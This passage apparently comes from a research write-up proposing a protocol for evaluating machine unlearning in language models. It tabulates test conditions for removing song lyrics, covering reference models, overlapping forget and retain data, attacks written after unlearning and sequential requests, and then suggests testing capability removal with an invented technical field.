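| A retrained reference exists | The reference and any scores based on it | The same reference, which only the scoring team can use | How often the unlearning team declares success and the scoring team disagrees |
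| Forget and retain content are separable | Labels for lines that requested songs share with songs to keep | Trained without the requested songs but with the others | Separate scores for unique lines, shared lines and similar songs |
| Questions are fixed and cooperative | The test questions, which attackers write after unlearning | The same reference, under the same attacks | Leaks above the reference's rate, and the number of attempts |
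| There is one request and no later change | Future requests and the schedule of updates | Trained without all songs requested so far, then given the same updates | Return of each earlier song, ability, total time and storage |
| All six | Everything above; it gets the model, then titles and lyrics as requests arrive | The last row's references, under the same attacks | All the results above, for the model and for the whole product |

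For the last two rows, the scoring team could send 20 rounds of requests, with fine-tuning or compression between some of them. Training 20 reference models would take a lot of compute, so the team might train them only for rounds 1, 5, 10 and 20. In the final row, the scoring team should also put copies of the lyrics in a search index, saved answers and stored memories, and report which routes the unlearning team found. Each method needs 24 runs, counting three for each condition, including the baseline. Repeated runs matter because several of the song results came from single runs that varied a good deal.

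The combined test can reveal problems that the separate ones miss. Suppose a method loses 5 per cent of other songs in the baseline, 10 per cent with an incomplete forget set and 15 per cent without retained data. If the two effects were additive, the method would lose 20 per cent under both conditions. If it lost 60 per cent instead, that would mean each problem makes the other worse, perhaps because the team chose poor forget text and had no retained text to limit the damage.

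The protocol needs some changes to test capability removal. The scoring team could plant documents about an invented technical field and train the reference model without them. The team would then have a complete list of the material responsible for the ability, and no model would learn anything dangerous. Some of the field's results should follow from ordinary chemistry or programming, so that the test also covers knowledge a model can rebuild from harmless facts. An invented field will still overlap less with useful science than virology does, so a method that passes could damage much more useful knowledge when a developer applies it to the real subject.
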